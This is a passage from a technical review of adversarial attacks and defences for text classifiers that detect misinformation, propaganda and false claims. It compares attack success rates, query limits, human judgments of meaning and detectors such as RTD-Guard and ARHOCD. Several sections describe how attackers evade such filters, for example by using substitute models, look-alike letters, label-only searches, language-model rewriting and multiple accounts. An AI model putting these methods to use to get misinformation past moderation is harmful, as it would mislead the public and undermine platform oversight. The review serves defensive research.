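All of these texts are reviews or news items sorted by topic. The substitutes were also presumably trained on the same public datasets as BERT, whereas a platform trains its filter on data that outsiders don't have. *Q-FAKER* (2025) addresses a harder problem, in which the substitute is trained on different data and the attacker gets only one attempt on the victim.

Transfer did much worse in a test on misinformation. In *CAMOUFLAGE*, Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) attacked four fact-checking systems that search for evidence and compare it with a political claim. They trained RoBERTa on similar claims as a substitute, ran four established word-level and character-level attacks on it, and allowed ten queries to the real system. On three of the systems, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. On the fourth, ClaimBuster, success rates were 11% to 27%. The substitute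 received only the claim, without evidence, so it resembled the target systems far less than the substitutes in SEP-Attack resembled theirs. The altered claims also had to pass strict checks on their meaning, which probably lowered the success rates further.

A substitute model can be useful even if its adversarial examples don't transfer. *Explain2Attack* (2020) describes an attack that uses one only to rank the words, then tries replacements on the real victim. This would save the ranking queries that BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack wasted on news articles in the 50-query test.

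### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether a change brings the text closer to changing the classifier's decision. Label-only attacks therefore begin by replacing words with random synonyms until the decision changes, which usually damages the text badly. They then restore original words or try closer synonyms, checking each repair with one query and keeping it if the decision stays changed.

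*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allowed 1,000 queries per text and reduced BERT's accuracy to between 0.1% and 2.8% on five datasets of reviews and topics. In every successful attack, random word changes at the start changed the classifier's label, and the remaining steps made the text more similar to the original. In a test with a smaller network on film-review sentences, the random start changed 39% of the words, but the finished texts differed from the originals in only 11%.

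*TextHacker* (2022) reports that genetic and swarm searches succeeded much less often than attacks designed to use only the predicted label when the limit was 2,000 queries or fewer.

When queries are tightly capped, label-only attacks can flip more decisions than attacks that use scores. Guo and colleagues tested several attacks against BERT with a cap of 50 queries per film-review sentence. The label-only attacks flipped 91% of decisions, while TextFooler, which uses scores, flipped 14%. Having access to scores is still no disadvantage, since an attacker can ignore them. TextFooler uses about 20 of its 50 queries to rank the words, and it flipped 73% when the cap rose to 150.

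The label-only attacks needed larger changes to succeed. The older ones replaced between 22% and 31% of the words, and even the new attack by Guo and colleagues replaced 14%. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 sentences that this attack had altered with 100 queries, and only 70% of the answers matched the original label. In many of the other cases, the classifier's new label may have been correct.

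The same study put HQA-Attack at 65% on this measure. Its developers had measured 87%, probably because they let it use all 1,000 queries. Both tests used the same number of volunteers and sentences, but different ones, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that with a tight query limit, label-only attacks produce worse texts but flip about as many labels.

CAMOUFLAGE, Bethany and colleagues' own attack, is the closest to what an outsider could do to a fact-checking service. One language model rewrites the whole claim, and a second revises the first one's instructions after each failure. The attack receives only "true" or "false" in response and is limited to ten queries. It succeeded on 20%, 30%, 40% and 97% of the claims against the four systems, an average of 47%. The 97% was against ClaimBuster, for which Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough info" as a wrong answer, so some of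 these successes may only have prevented a verdict. The average for the other three systems was 30%. Without the second model, the average over all four was still 41%, so most of the successes came from rewriting the claim repeatedly with the same instructions.

### What query limits and hidden scores would prevent

Hiding the scores would stop anyone from running BERT-ATTACK, BeamAttack or TREPAT directly against a platform. It would do little against label-only attacks, and nothing against texts that the attacker has prepared on a substitute classifier. It also wouldn't stop a trained XARELLO, which uses the scores during training but during the attack only checks whether the decision has flipped.

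Capping queries at 50 reduced BERT-ATTACK's success rate against BERT from 77% to 31% on fact checking and from 96% to zero on news. Under the same cap, TREPAT still succeeded 64% of the time on fact checking and 30% on news, and CAMOUFLAGE needed only ten queries.

A cap is also hard to enforce. Someone with 20 accounts has 20 times the allowance, unless the platform recognises the posts as versions of the same text. And many attackers don't care which of their messages gets through. Suppose an attack succeeds on one text in five within the cap, as CAMOUFLAGE did against the most resistant system. If the attacker tries ten different messages and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Other accounts can then copy the successful wording without further testing.

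Neither measure changes the classifier itself. A developer who adopts them still needs to test it with full scores and no query cap, because those tests can reveal weaknesses that an attacker might exploit in another way.

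## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

When an attack flips a classifier's decision, the new decision is a mistake only if the original label still applies. BODEGA assumes the label still applies if the altered text is very similar to the original. Across small samples that people checked by hand, the share of texts that kept their meaning ranged from 7% to 99%.

### The manual evaluation in InCrediblAE

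Przybyła and colleagues randomly sampled 100 successful examples from each team's attack on the adversarially trained RoBERTa on the fact-checking task. One organiser and one participant compared each altered text with its original, with the differences highlighted, and judged whether the altered text kept the meaning, changed it, or no longer made sense. A third annotator settled disagreements.

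Cohen's kappa for the two annotators was 0.52, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If they used the three labels about as often as those labels appear in the final results, they agreed on 70% to 75% of the pairs.

The table compares the annotators' verdicts with the automatic measures for the same task and victim.

| Team | Success rate | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Meaning preserved |
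|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% |

The human ranking is almost the reverse of the automatic one, partly because the BODEGA score rises with the success rate, while the annotators saw only successful attacks. But the semantic similarity score, measured with BLEURT, also covers only successful attacks and is just as misleading. It was higher for TextTrojaners' texts than for MMU_NLP's, although annotators found the meaning preserved in 7% of TextTrojaners' texts and 96% of MMU_NLP's. The score can stay high when an attack ruins the claim but leaves the evidence unchanged.

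SINAI's look-alike symbols change the classifier's input but hardly change what a person reads. Demirok, Mergen and colleagues (2024), in *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2024*, explain the appeal of this approach with the sentence "The capital city of Turkiye is Ankara," which becomes false if "Ankara" is replaced with any other city. Their attack keeps the name but uses look-alike letters or a space inside the word to make it hard for the classifier to recognise. The spaces sometimes backfired, and annotators marked many of TurQUaz's texts as nonsense.

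Annotators judged that 63% of TextTrojaners' altered texts had changed in meaning and 30% made no sense. TextTrojaners' attack was later extended into BeamAttack. Fazla and colleagues attribute the changed meanings to RoBERTa's suggestions, and much of the nonsense to deleted words. The organisers noticed altered times and places in OpenFact's texts.

Multiplying the success rate by the share of preserved meanings gives a rough estimate of how often each attack changed the classifier's decision while preserving the text's meaning. The estimate is 65% for MMU_NLP, 62% for TurQUaz and 50% for SINAI, but only 11% for OpenFact and 7% for TextTrojaners. RoBERTa was therefore still easy to fool without changing the meaning. SINAI and TurQUaz changed how words are written, and MMU_NLP combined such changes with word replacement.

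Earlier evidence also favours character changes. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to classify texts altered by HotFlip's character-level attack, the participants' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. But readers may distrust a post with oddly shaped letters even if its meaning is clear, and InCrediblAE's annotators didn't rate how much they trusted the texts.

### How far the InCrediblAE result applies

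The organisers chose fact checking because small edits are especially likely to change the correct label there, so the 7% and 11% are weak evidence about propaganda, rumours or news.

The instructions were also strict, listing changed names, years and places as examples of changed meaning. The attacker can edit the evidence as well as the claim, so an altered date in the evidence could count as a change of meaning even if it had nothing to do with the claim. The original label was probably still correct for more than 7% of TextTrojaners' texts, but the evaluation doesn't show how many more.

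Testing only the hardened victim, RoBERTa, is less of a problem for TextTrojaners' result. On fact checking, the team's texts stayed slightly closer to the originals against RoBERTa than against BERT or the BiLSTM, although a more robust classifier might be expected to force larger changes. Annotators would therefore probably have rated the texts no higher for those two victims. The victim made a much bigger difference on propaganda, where the team's average semantic similarity was 0.80 against the BiLSTM and 0.55 against RoBERTa.

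With 100 texts per team, the 7% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The difference between OpenFact and TextTrojaners could be due to chance, but the gap between these two teams and the three leading teams is far too large for chance to explain.

### BODEGA's best examples

The BODEGA paper reports a much better result for BERT-ATTACK. Przybyła and colleagues took the 20 altered texts with the highest BODEGA scores in each of four tasks, all from attacks on the BiLSTM, and classified the changes themselves:

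| Type of change | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Punctuation or typing error | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Grammar | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Change confined to a few minor sentences | 13 | – | – | 2 |
| Large change of meaning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

They counted only the last row as failures, so 66 of the 80 texts (82.5%) passed. Just 23 were fully synonymous with the originals.

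The results differ from InCrediblAE's mainly because the researchers chose the texts differently. BERT-ATTACK flipped the BiLSTM's decision on about 350 fact-checking texts, and the researchers chose the 20 with the highest scores, or the top 6%. InCrediblAE drew its examples at random from all successful attacks. Palöri's attack is similar to BERT-ATTACK, and only 14% of the texts in its random sample kept their meaning.

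The BiLSTM is also the easiest victim to fool, so very small edits can be enough. In eight of the 15 fact-checking texts that passed, the attack had changed only punctuation or introduced what looked like a typing error. Finally, the categories are more lenient than InCrediblAE's. Przybyła and colleagues passed a news article in which "east Aleppo" had become "south Aleppo", because the rest of the article still conveyed the message. Under InCrediblAE's instructions, a changed place name would normally count as a change of meaning.

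Even in this favourable sample, many texts outside news and propaganda failed to keep their meaning. The meaning changed substantially in a quarter of the top fact-checking texts and 40% of the top rumour threads. In a rumour thread, the replies often drift off topic instead of repeating the first post, so one bad substitution in that post can change the message of the whole thread.

### What the extended BeamAttack inserts

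The extended BeamAttack changed only one word in about 36% of its 6,503 successful examples, but a single change can destroy the meaning. In one example, the claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants". The new sentence is grammatical, but it no longer means that the band broke up. In a tweet that quoted Voltaire on fanaticism, the attack replaced so many words with "advertisement" and similar strings that the quotation became unreadable.

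Fazla and colleagues suggest that "advertisement" (inserted 488 times) signals commercial intent to the classifier, while "facts" (559 times) makes a text look factual, but they don't report which label each word made more likely. Inserting the words into random texts and measuring how the probability changes would test this directly.

### When a flip is not a mistake

If an edit reverses the correct label, a good classifier should reverse its decision too. With two labels, a flip can mean four different things:

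| | Correct label stays the same | Correct label is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Victim was right about the original | The attack caused a mistake | The victim is still right |
| Victim was wrong about the original | The attack corrected a mistake | The victim is still wrong |

An untargeted success rate counts all four.

InCrediblAE's annotation guidelines include an example in which the alteration reverses the correct label. The evidence describes Carol Danvers as a character in Marvel's products. The original claim calls her a real person, and the altered claim calls her a fictional person. A classifier that labels the altered claim as supported is correct, and the claim is now useless to anyone who wanted to spread the original falsehood. The reverse happened in BODEGA, where BERT-ATTACK made a true claim false by changing a film's year from 1986 to 1987.

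An attack's result is harder to interpret when the altered text is nonsense. For example, evidence can neither support nor refute an altered claim that a band stopped being pants. BODEGA has no label for such cases, so the victim classifier must assign one of two labels that don't fit. A change from one to the other reveals little about the classifier's ability to check facts.

In other tasks, the correct label can stay the same even when the meaning changes. For example, inserting "advertisement" changes neither a news article's outlet nor the source of a rumour. If the word flips the decision, the classifier is relying on a cue unrelated to credibility, which is a weakness even if the altered text is gibberish. Such a flip can help a developer find faults, but when the text is gibberish, it shouldn't count in an estimate of how much misinformation would get past the filter, because nobody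 could use that text to spread the original message.

In propaganda detection, a word substitution can preserve the facts in a sentence but change its correct label. Replacing "regime" with "government", for example, may remove the loaded language that made the sentence count as propaganda. Morris and colleagues give a similar example for a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In some tasks, therefore, even an accurate measure of similarity in meaning can't show whether the original label is still correct.

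### Human studies of other attacks

The first evaluations of word substitution suggested that the altered texts largely kept their meaning. Jin and colleagues had people rate 200 texts altered by TextFooler as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average ratings were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs.

Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two texts similar because only a few words differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 they considered acceptable. In one review, TextFooler had changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

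Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had crowd workers rate individual substitutions. Shown with some surrounding text, 24% of TextFooler's substitutions reached an average rating of at least "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved. The figure was 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE. To get from single words to complete attacks, they used the formula

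share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of acceptable substitutions. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

The formula treats substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of how many attacks are valid generous, partly because readers are likely to object more as changes add up. But some texts may offer better synonyms than others. Acceptable substitutions would then cluster in those texts, and more attacks would be valid than the formula predicts. The standard is also strict, since one poor substitution in an unimportant place makes the whole attack invalid.

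A test based on labels gives a much milder result. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine word-level attacks on film and service reviews. Participants labelled texts as positive or negative without seeing the originals. They chose the correct label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones.

People correctly labelled 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 71.1% of those altered by BERT-ATTACK, but only 55.4% of those altered by BAE and CLARE, which is barely better than guessing. OpenFact used CLARE on the fact-checking task, so OpenFact's poor result with InCrediblAE's annotators is not surprising.

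Altered texts keep their labels more often than their exact meanings, because a reader can often tell that a garbled review is negative. But some attacks change the label too. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes a review in which an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", turning criticism into praise.

Participants in the 2023 survey suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. They were more suspicious when an attack had changed more words, but the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether they chose the correct label. The smaller changes that a wider beam finds may thus make a text less conspicuous without making readers more likely to label it correctly. The study covered only reviews of up to 50 words, and Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included small and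 large changes in equal numbers, so their averages don't describe the typical output of each attack.

### Why so few replacements are synonyms

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) hid a word in a news item and took BERT's 30 best suggestions for replacing it. On average, the list contained 0.08 synonyms that matched the sense of the original word and 0.06 antonyms, so antonyms were almost as common as correct synonyms. The extended BeamAttack gets its candidate replacements in the same way, from RoBERTa.

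Counter-fitted word vectors did better, averaging 0.22 matching synonyms and no antonyms among 30 candidates. Even PWWS, which takes its substitutes from a thesaurus, chose a synonym for the right sense for only 20% of 26,600 replaced words.

Chiang and Lee used WordNet to decide what counts as a synonym. This is a strict test because WordNet doesn't list every word that would work in a particular sentence, so the true share of usable candidates is probably higher. But the crowd workers' low ratings of BERT-based substitutions suggest that the share is still small.

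### Making attacks preserve meaning

Filtering candidates by their similarity to the original word helps preserve meaning, but it makes the attacks much less successful. When Hauser and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the vectors of the old and new word, BERT-ATTACK's success rate fell from 79% to 21% on news topics and from 93% to 50% on Yelp reviews. TextFooler already applies this threshold, but the crowd workers still rejected three-quarters of its substitutions. Morris and colleagues proposed a threshold of 0.9, which is safer but, according to Hauser and colleagues, also excludes substitutions that people accept.

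Comparing whole sentences is less effective at ensuring that the altered text keeps its meaning. BAE required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936 in the test, far above BERT-ATTACK's 0.2, but received the lowest ratings of the four attacks.

Fazla and colleagues suggest taking replacements from a large language model. This may preserve meaning better, since the two linguists who judged TREPAT's rephrasings usually preferred them on that criterion. An attack on a fact-checking classifier could also leave names, numbers and dates unchanged. That would prevent many of the changes InCrediblAE's organisers noticed in OpenFact's texts, but not the change from "real" to "fictional".

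Word substitution can succeed even under strict requirements. In the crowdsourcing experiments of *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed words in a text while watching how a sentiment classifier responded. They produced a substantial number of adversarial examples that preserved the meaning of the original texts. These examples were no more natural than those of the best algorithms, but people needed far fewer attempts to produce them.

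A better automatic measure would let researchers check thousands of examples without asking people about each one. InCrediblAE's organisers have published their 600 annotated pairs for this purpose. Any replacement for BLEURT should at least rank MMU_NLP's fact-checking texts above those of TextTrojaners.

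## Defences that retrain the classifier or check its input

A defence against word substitution can make the attack fail or force the attacker to damage the text so badly that it is no longer worth posting. Developers can retrain the classifier on altered texts, or check each text for signs of tampering without changing the classifier. Both methods have produced large gains in published tests, but most of those tests used attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

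### Adversarial training in InCrediblAE

Przybyła and colleagues prepared InCrediblAE's adversarially trained victim, a RoBERTa classifier, as follows:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the unaltered training texts for one epoch (one pass through the data).
2. They ran BERT-ATTACK on the training texts and kept the altered texts that flipped the decision.
3. They fine-tuned the classifier for one more epoch on the original texts and the successful adversarial examples together, giving each altered text the label of its original.

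The second step takes a lot of computation. BERT-ATTACK needs about 147 queries per fact-checking text when BERT is the victim. At that rate, attacking all 172,763 training claims would take about 25 million queries. News articles take even longer to attack, so the organisers altered only 6,000 of the 60,235 articles in the training set.

The organisers also generated the adversarial examples only once, so the examples exploit weaknesses that the classifier had after its first epoch. The second epoch may give the classifier new weaknesses, which the organisers did not search for.

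The table compares success rates against the ordinary BERT classifier and the hardened RoBERTa. In each cell, the first figure is for BERT.

| Attack | Propaganda | Hyperpartisan news | Fact checking | Rumours | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 70% / 32% | 96% / 67% | 77% / 79% | 44% / 41% | 74% / 68% |
| Palöri | 97% / 54% | 96% / 57% | 98% / 100% | 45% / 47% | 96% / 99% |
| TurQUaz | 68% / 26% | 84% / 47% | 100% / 100% | 38% / 28% | 96% / 75% |
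| SINAI | 43% / 31% | 27% / 41% | 97% / 50% | 14% / 10% | 47% / 18% |
| OpenFact | 97% / 93% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 78% / 71% | 91% / 99% |
| Extended BeamAttack | 98% / 97% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 80% / 87% | 98% / 100% |

On the propaganda and news tasks, the hardened classifier resisted BERT-ATTACK much better than BERT did, and it also resisted Palöri's similar attack. The two strongest attacks still flipped at least 93% of its decisions on both tasks.

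The extended BeamAttack needed an average of 10,287 queries per sentence to reach its 97% success rate on propaganda, while Fazla and colleagues report 1,373 for a search of the same size against BERT. The altered sentences were also worse, with an average semantic similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.77 against BERT, and a BODEGA score of 0.45, compared with 0.69. Many of these sentences would probably be useless to a propagandist. However, OpenFact flipped 93% of the same classifier's decisions with an average semantic similarity of 0.75, so the poor quality is partly due to BeamAttack's choice of words.

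On fact checking, the hardened classifier was no harder to fool than BERT. BERT-ATTACK flipped slightly more of the hardened classifier's decisions, and the extended BeamAttack flipped all of them, with a slightly higher BODEGA score than against BERT (0.82 compared with 0.79). BeamAttack also used fewer queries per text (499 compared with 1,391), but these counts aren't comparable because Fazla and colleagues used a wider search and a different word ranking for RoBERTa.

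Wrong labels are a more likely cause of this result than a shortage of training examples. If BERT-ATTACK succeeded about as often on the training claims as on the test claims, it produced over 100,000 adversarial examples for fact checking, compared with at most 6,000 for news. But BERT-ATTACK sometimes makes a true claim false, for instance by changing a year, and the altered claim still goes into the training data as true. Training on many such examples would teach the classifier to ignore the differences between claim and evidence that it needs to detect. Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to remove the examples whose meaning had changed and train again.

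It is also unknown how much of the improvement on the other tasks comes from adversarial training, because InCrediblAE did not include a RoBERTa model trained without it. RoBERTa and BERT differ in their original training, and the organisers fine-tuned BERT for five epochs instead of two. SINAI's results suggest that such differences matter. Its look-alike letters flipped 97% of BERT's fact-checking decisions but only 50% of RoBERTa's, even though the BERT-ATTACK examples used in adversarial training contain replaced words and no look-alike letters. RoBERTa can break an unfamiliar character into bytes and keep the rest of the word, whereas BERT may lose the whole word. This difference alone could account for much of the drop.

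### Comparisons with an untreated classifier

Zhu and colleagues tested adversarial training by adding 1,000 examples from the original BeamAttack to the training data of a convolutional network that classifies film reviews, then attacking it again. The attack's success rate fell from 99.87% to 99.75%. The share of words it had to change rose from 8.20% to 8.67%, and the number of queries it used rose from 563 to 606. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training effectively improved robustness, but these differences would barely hinder an attacker.

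Adversarial training had a larger effect in a test on rumours. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked BERT classifiers trained on PHEME, a collection of 6,425 tweets about news events, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Adversarial training lowered the success rate of DeepWordBug from 57% to 51%, of TREPAT from 44% to 40%, and of Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler from 58% to 49%. The strongest attack, ExplainDrive, finds important words with explanation methods such as LIME and then alters them in several ways. Its success rate fell from 75% to 63%. These reductions of 4 to 12 percentage points are a better guide to the effect of adversarial training on misinformation classifiers than the comparison with BERT in InCrediblAE, which also involved a change of model.

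Some methods avoid the cost of running an attack by altering the word vectors instead of the words. The developer calculates the gradient g of the classifier's loss with respect to the vectors v of a text, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss:

v′ = v + ε × g / ‖g‖

where ε is the size of the step. The classifier then trains on v′ with the original label. This takes one gradient calculation per text instead of hundreds of queries. Yang and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2025 called fast adversarial training, which starts each step from changes it calculated earlier in training.

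Training on altered vectors had almost no effect in the rumour test. The success rates of DeepWordBug, the tightened TextFooler and TREPAT stayed within about one percentage point of their rates against plain BERT, and ExplainDrive's fell from 75% to 72%. This may be because the altered vectors lie between those of real words, so the classifier learns to handle inputs that no attacker can write. FTML, an older method, moves the vectors of synonyms closer together during training. It lowered the success rates of the word and character attacks to 44%, but TREPAT, which rephrases whole passages, did slightly better against it than against plain BERT.

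Success rates don't measure how such training affects accuracy on unaltered texts. Chai and colleagues warn that constraining a classifier too strongly during training may lower that accuracy. The size of any such loss from fast adversarial training is an open question here. The film-review network's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 83.3% after adversarial training, though it also had 1,000 more texts to learn from.

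### Masking words that look substituted

A platform may not want to retrain its classifier, or may buy it from another company and be unable to. It can instead try to recognise altered texts as they arrive. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, do this with ELECTRA, a publicly available language model. (They are a different team from the one behind the original BeamAttack.)

ELECTRA was a good fit because of how Google trained it. A small masked language model replaced some of the words in ordinary text with plausible alternatives, and a second model, the discriminator, learned to tell which words were replacements. A word-substitution attack also leaves replaced words in a text, so RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without any further training:

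1. The discriminator gives each word, or piece of a word, a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious ones.
3. It submits both the text and the masked version to the classifier, and notes the probability of the label that the unmasked text received.
4. If that probability changes too much, it flags the text as adversarial.

The score is the squared change in probability,

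S = (p − p_masked)²

and the usual threshold is 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3. The method relies on adversarial examples being fragile. An attack normally stops as soon as the label flips, so the new label depends on a few replaced words. An ordinary text should keep its label when five odd-looking words disappear.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an e-mail scam. The classifier's label changed from science and technology (97% confidence) to world news (54%). RTD-Guard masked most of the inserted words, and the classifier returned to science and technology with 96% confidence. The probability of world news therefore fell from 0.54 to at most 0.04, which gives a score of at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

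Zhu, Li and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on news topics and on film and restaurant reviews. They attacked BERT with TextFooler, its tightened version, PWWS and BAE. The table compares RTD-Guard with earlier detectors, each set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts. The shares of altered texts caught cover all 12 combinations of attack and dataset. The last column gives the time taken to process 2,444 news items, which takes the classifier alone 8.9 seconds.

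| Detector | What it measures | Average share caught | Lowest share caught | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How unpredictable the text is to GPT-2 | 35% | 14% | 123 |
| MLE | How unusual the classifier's internal features are | 64% | 28% | 41 |
| FGWS | Effect of replacing rare words with common synonyms | 77% | 62% | 78 |
| RDE | A more robust version of the MLE measure | 92% | 84% | 64 |
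| GradMask | Effect of masking the words with the largest gradients | 95% | 91% | 168 |
| WDR | Effect of deleting each word in turn | 96% | 91% | 384 |
| RTD-Guard | Effect of masking words that look replaced | 98% | 96% | 35 |

RTD-Guard caught the most adversarial examples and was also the fastest. Perplexity did badly because a well-chosen substitution hardly makes a sentence less predictable. MLE, RDE and GradMask need access to the classifier's internals. WDR needs one query per word and adversarial examples to train on. RTD-Guard needs only two queries and works without access to the classifier's internals or adversarial examples for training.

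GradMask performs almost as well as RTD-Guard but is more prone to false alarms. In an unaltered review, the words with the largest gradients are often the ones that carry the opinion, so masking several of them changes the classifier's decision. RTD-Guard masks the words that look most out of place, which in an unaltered text are more often names and rare terms that matter less to the label. Zhu, Li and colleagues also tried deleting the suspicious words or replacing them with new ones, and the results were nearly the same, so finding the right words matters more than how they are then handled.

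A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for a platform. If 100 of 10,000 posts were adversarial examples, RTD-Guard would catch about 98 of them and wrongly flag 990 of the other posts, so about nine out of ten alarms would be false. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to misinformation. The shortest texts in the test were news items with a median length of 44 words. In a propaganda sentence of 22 words, masking five removes almost a quarter of the text, which could easily change the classifier's label for an unaltered sentence. Twitter threads are full of slang, links and user names that may look like replacements. In fact checking, a masked name or year may decide whether the claim is true.

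Zhu, Li and colleagues didn't test a beam-search attack. RTD-Guard might do well against the extended BeamAttack's replacements, because they come from a masked language model, as do those in ELECTRA's training and in BAE. RTD-Guard caught at least 98% of BAE's texts. A phrase like "stopped being pants" should also stand out. Deleted words are harder to handle, because they leave nothing to mask.

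### Averaging over rewritten copies

Chai and colleagues developed a defence for harmful content in general, including hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. A language model, LLaMA, rewrites each incoming text N times while keeping its meaning. The classifier scores the original and all the rewrites, and the average probability decides the label. The defence doesn't try to detect tampering, but an attacker's chosen word will be missing from many of the rewrites.

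They also derive a lower bound on how often the average gives the correct label:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) × δ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the classifier's probabilities across texts with the same meaning, and δ is the distance between their mean and the decision threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, the bound is zero for a single text and 0.9 for ten.

The formula assumes that errors on the different versions are independent. Rewrites of one text share many words, so the classifier will often misjudge several of them at once. If the probabilities had a correlation of 0.5, the bound for ten texts would be 0.45 instead of 0.9. The derivation also assumes that the mean is on the correct side of the threshold. If the classifier is usually wrong about a message however it is worded, adding rewrites makes the error more certain.

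The table gives success rates on the rumour tweets.

| Defence | DeepWordBug | Tightened TextFooler | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| Detecting and restoring altered words | 32% | 30% | 34% | 41% |
| One corrected copy from a language model | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| Average over rewrites | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
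| Average over rewrites and five classifiers | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Cleaning up the input helped far more than adversarial training. Most of the gain comes from having a language model rewrite the text at all, since an older method that uses only one purified version did almost as well as averaging over several, and slightly better against TREPAT.

The full system, ARHOCD, uses BERT, RoBERTa and three related models as classifiers. It gives less weight to rewrites on which the classifiers disagree, and to classifiers whose scores vary a lot between rewrites. A small neural network refines these weights. Chai and colleagues train the classifiers and the weighting network in turn on adversarial examples, using separate data for each.

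Chai and colleagues trained ARHOCD on examples from DeepWordBug, the tightened TextFooler and TREPAT. On the rumour data, these attacks then succeeded 10.6% of the time, and ExplainDrive, which was not used in training, succeeded 13.2% of the time. Against the best competing defences, ExplainDrive succeeded about 15% of the time. Chai and colleagues had given those defences the same five classifiers as ARHOCD and a way of generating and combining several versions of each text.

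ExplainDrive's success rate against the full version of ARHOCD was 13%. It rose to 31% with BERT as the only classifier, to 17% without adversarial training, and to 15% with fixed weights. Using several different classifiers therefore matters most, and the weighting adds little. ARHOCD also has to run each post through a language model, then run all five classifiers on the post and its rewrites. With nine rewrites, that makes 50 classifications per post, though Chai and colleagues judged the running time practical.

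Rewriting is riskier for some credibility tasks than for rumour detection. Language models tend to soften crude or loaded wording, as TREPAT's did, and many sentences are propaganda because of their loaded wording. Rewriting an unaltered propaganda sentence might therefore lower the average score below the threshold, so that the classifier misses it. In fact checking, a language model might correct a false claim while rewriting it.

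### Training on the most harmful of six rewrites

*MANTIS* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that uses complete rewrites of articles, as a defence against people who use a language model to restyle fake news. GPT-5-mini rewrote each training article in six ways: in the style of a mainstream newspaper, in the style of a tabloid, in neutral language, in more emotional language, as public information, and as a bid for attention. It was told to keep the factual claims. Two people compared 60 rewrites from the test collection with the original articles and found that 58 kept the claims.

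The classifier is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. At each training step, it scores all six versions of an article, and the training uses the one with the highest loss:

total loss = λ × loss on the original + (1 − λ) × loss on the worst rewrite

with λ at about 0.7. The rewrites stay the same throughout, but the choice among them follows the classifier's current weaknesses. InCrediblAE's training had no such adjustment. Once trained, the classifier needs only one run per article.

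The test used new articles and three rewrites of each. For fake articles, these were the mainstream, neutral and public-information versions, and for real articles, they were the other three versions. The table gives the share of correctly classified articles for which at least one rewrite changed the classifier's decision. SheepDog and AdSent are earlier defences against changes of style and sentiment.

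| Classifier | PolitiFact (politics) | GossipCop (celebrity news) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| SheepDog | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| AdSent | 8.6% | 12.9% |
| MANTIS, trained only on originals | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| MANTIS, random rewrite instead of the worst | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| MANTIS | 7.5% | 5.1% |

The GossipCop result is more reliable than the PolitiFact result because it comes from 1,584 test articles rather than 90. Choosing the worst rewrite nearly halved the flips on GossipCop, while random rewrites made hardly any difference. On PolitiFact, MANTIS's lead over AdSent amounts to about one article. Training on the rewrites didn't reduce performance on unaltered articles. The F-score, averaged over real and fake news, rose from 77.7% to 78.6% on GossipCop and from 93.0% to 93.5% on PolitiFact.

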